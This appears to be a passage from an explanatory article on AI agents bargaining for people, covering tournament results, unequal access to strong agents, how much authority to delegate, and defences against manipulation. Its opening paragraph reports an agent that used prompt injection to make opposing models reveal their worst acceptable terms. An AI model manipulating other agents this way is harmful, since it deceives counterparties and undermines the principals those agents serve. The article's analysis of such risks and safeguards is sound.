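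A different agent took the most value for itself by manipulating the other model with *prompt injection*, which means slipping text into a conversation that another model treats as an instruction from its own user. This made opponents reveal the worst terms they would accept, and the agent then held out for those terms. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of all agents, and because the competition counted these ratings, it did not win overall. A principal who expects never to meet the other side again might care only about the money, and on that measure this agent ranked first.

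The results differ from those of Anthropic's experiments partly because the designs differed. All the agents in the tournament ran on one model, so only their instructions could make them perform differently, and participants had several days to test and refine those instructions. In Project Deal, an aggressive instruction was often a remark in a brief interview. The tournament's model, GPT-4o mini, was also weak and didn't reason step by step unless its instructions told it to. Newer models usually do this anyway, so telling them to prepare should help less. Vaccaro and colleagues also didn't assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in general.

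### Unequal agents

If a better model gets better terms and the person on the losing side doesn't notice, access to agents becomes a source of bargaining power. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never pay for a professional, but could also widen the gap if the best ones go first to those with the most money. Shahidi and colleagues also argue that agents could help inexperienced negotiators. Someone who buys a house once in ten years faces professionals who sell houses every week, and an agent drawing on millions of past deals could make up for that lack of experience. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a market of AI agents could deepen inequality.

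People already have to pay to use some of the best agents. According to Clubic, OpenAI offers its *dots*, personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and Meta charges for using its Muse agent beyond a free allowance.

How much this matters depends on what people would do otherwise. A buyer who moves from no agent to a cheap one may gain more than a rich seller who moves from a good agent to the best one. Project Deal didn't test this, because nobody in it bargained for themselves. It does show that a person with a weaker agent gets a worse deal when the other side has a stronger one. Ratings and complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem, since participants judged both models' deals equally fair.

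### How much authority should an agent have?

The Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the questions included how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic was also considering a digitally signed document that would set out the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. The article relied on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

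Such a document would resemble a power of attorney. Clubic compares it to the *mandate* in the French civil code, which since 1804 has let one person act for another within agreed limits. That law doesn't automatically extend to AI agents, because they aren't people. In its account of Project Deal, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

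A signed document could also let the other side check an agent's limits, which strategic delegation requires. If the workshop's owner shows the buyer a mandate to sell for no less than 280, that is a commitment and may raise the price, but showing a mandate that lets the agent go down to 200 invites an offer of 200. A user might therefore want to prove that the agent has authority to sign while keeping its price limits secret.

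Keeping the principal's limit from the agent itself gives more protection. An agent that knows only that it may pay up to 250, and must ask before going higher, can't be tricked into revealing that its principal would pay 300. The drawback is that the agent has to interrupt the principal more often.

#### When to ask

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the principal's answer would change the decision, *L* the loss it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

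*pL* > *c*

The median item in Project Deal cost 12 dollars. If there is a 20% chance that a purchase is worthless to the buyer, an agent that asks the buyer first saves 2.40 dollars on average, which is less than three minutes' pay at 60 dollars an hour. For a job offer with the same chance of a 5,000-dollar mistake, asking saves 1,000 dollars on average.

The more agents a person has, the more time it takes to answer their questions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. People in that position can't check every step of every negotiation, so they have to choose in advance which decisions an agent must bring to them.

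Letting an agent ask for new instructions also changes the bargaining. The owner's lawyer could hold out for 280 because nobody could change the lawyer's instructions. If an agent can get new instructions within seconds, its opponent has a reason to refuse its offer and wait for it to ask. A principal who wants the agent's limit to be believed may have to give up the chance to correct it during the talks.

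Even when an agent does ask, its principal may simply follow its advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Bargaining is a different task, and a person may have firmer views about the price of their own house. Still, an agent that has misunderstood its principal will probably recommend the wrong deal, and the principal may approve it. Setting limits before the talks begin avoids this influence, as long as the agent doesn't also suggest the limits.

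#### How suspicious to be

The tournament shows what can happen to an agent that trusts its opponent too readily. But suspicion also harmed the three agents that mistook each other's conflicting work for deliberate obstruction, and an agent that treats every unusual message as an attack will turn down good offers. One way to limit both risks is to let the agent be friendly in conversation while a separate program, which doesn't read the other side's messages, refuses any deal outside the principal's limits. This would stop a manipulated agent from signing a ruinous contract, but not from revealing what it knows.

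Human agents work under rules that address some of these problems. Project Swap, as reported by Realtid, notes that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. It suggests that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent understands the client it represents. By Project Swap's measure, an agent would misjudge 39% of the pairs in such a test after a five-minute chat.
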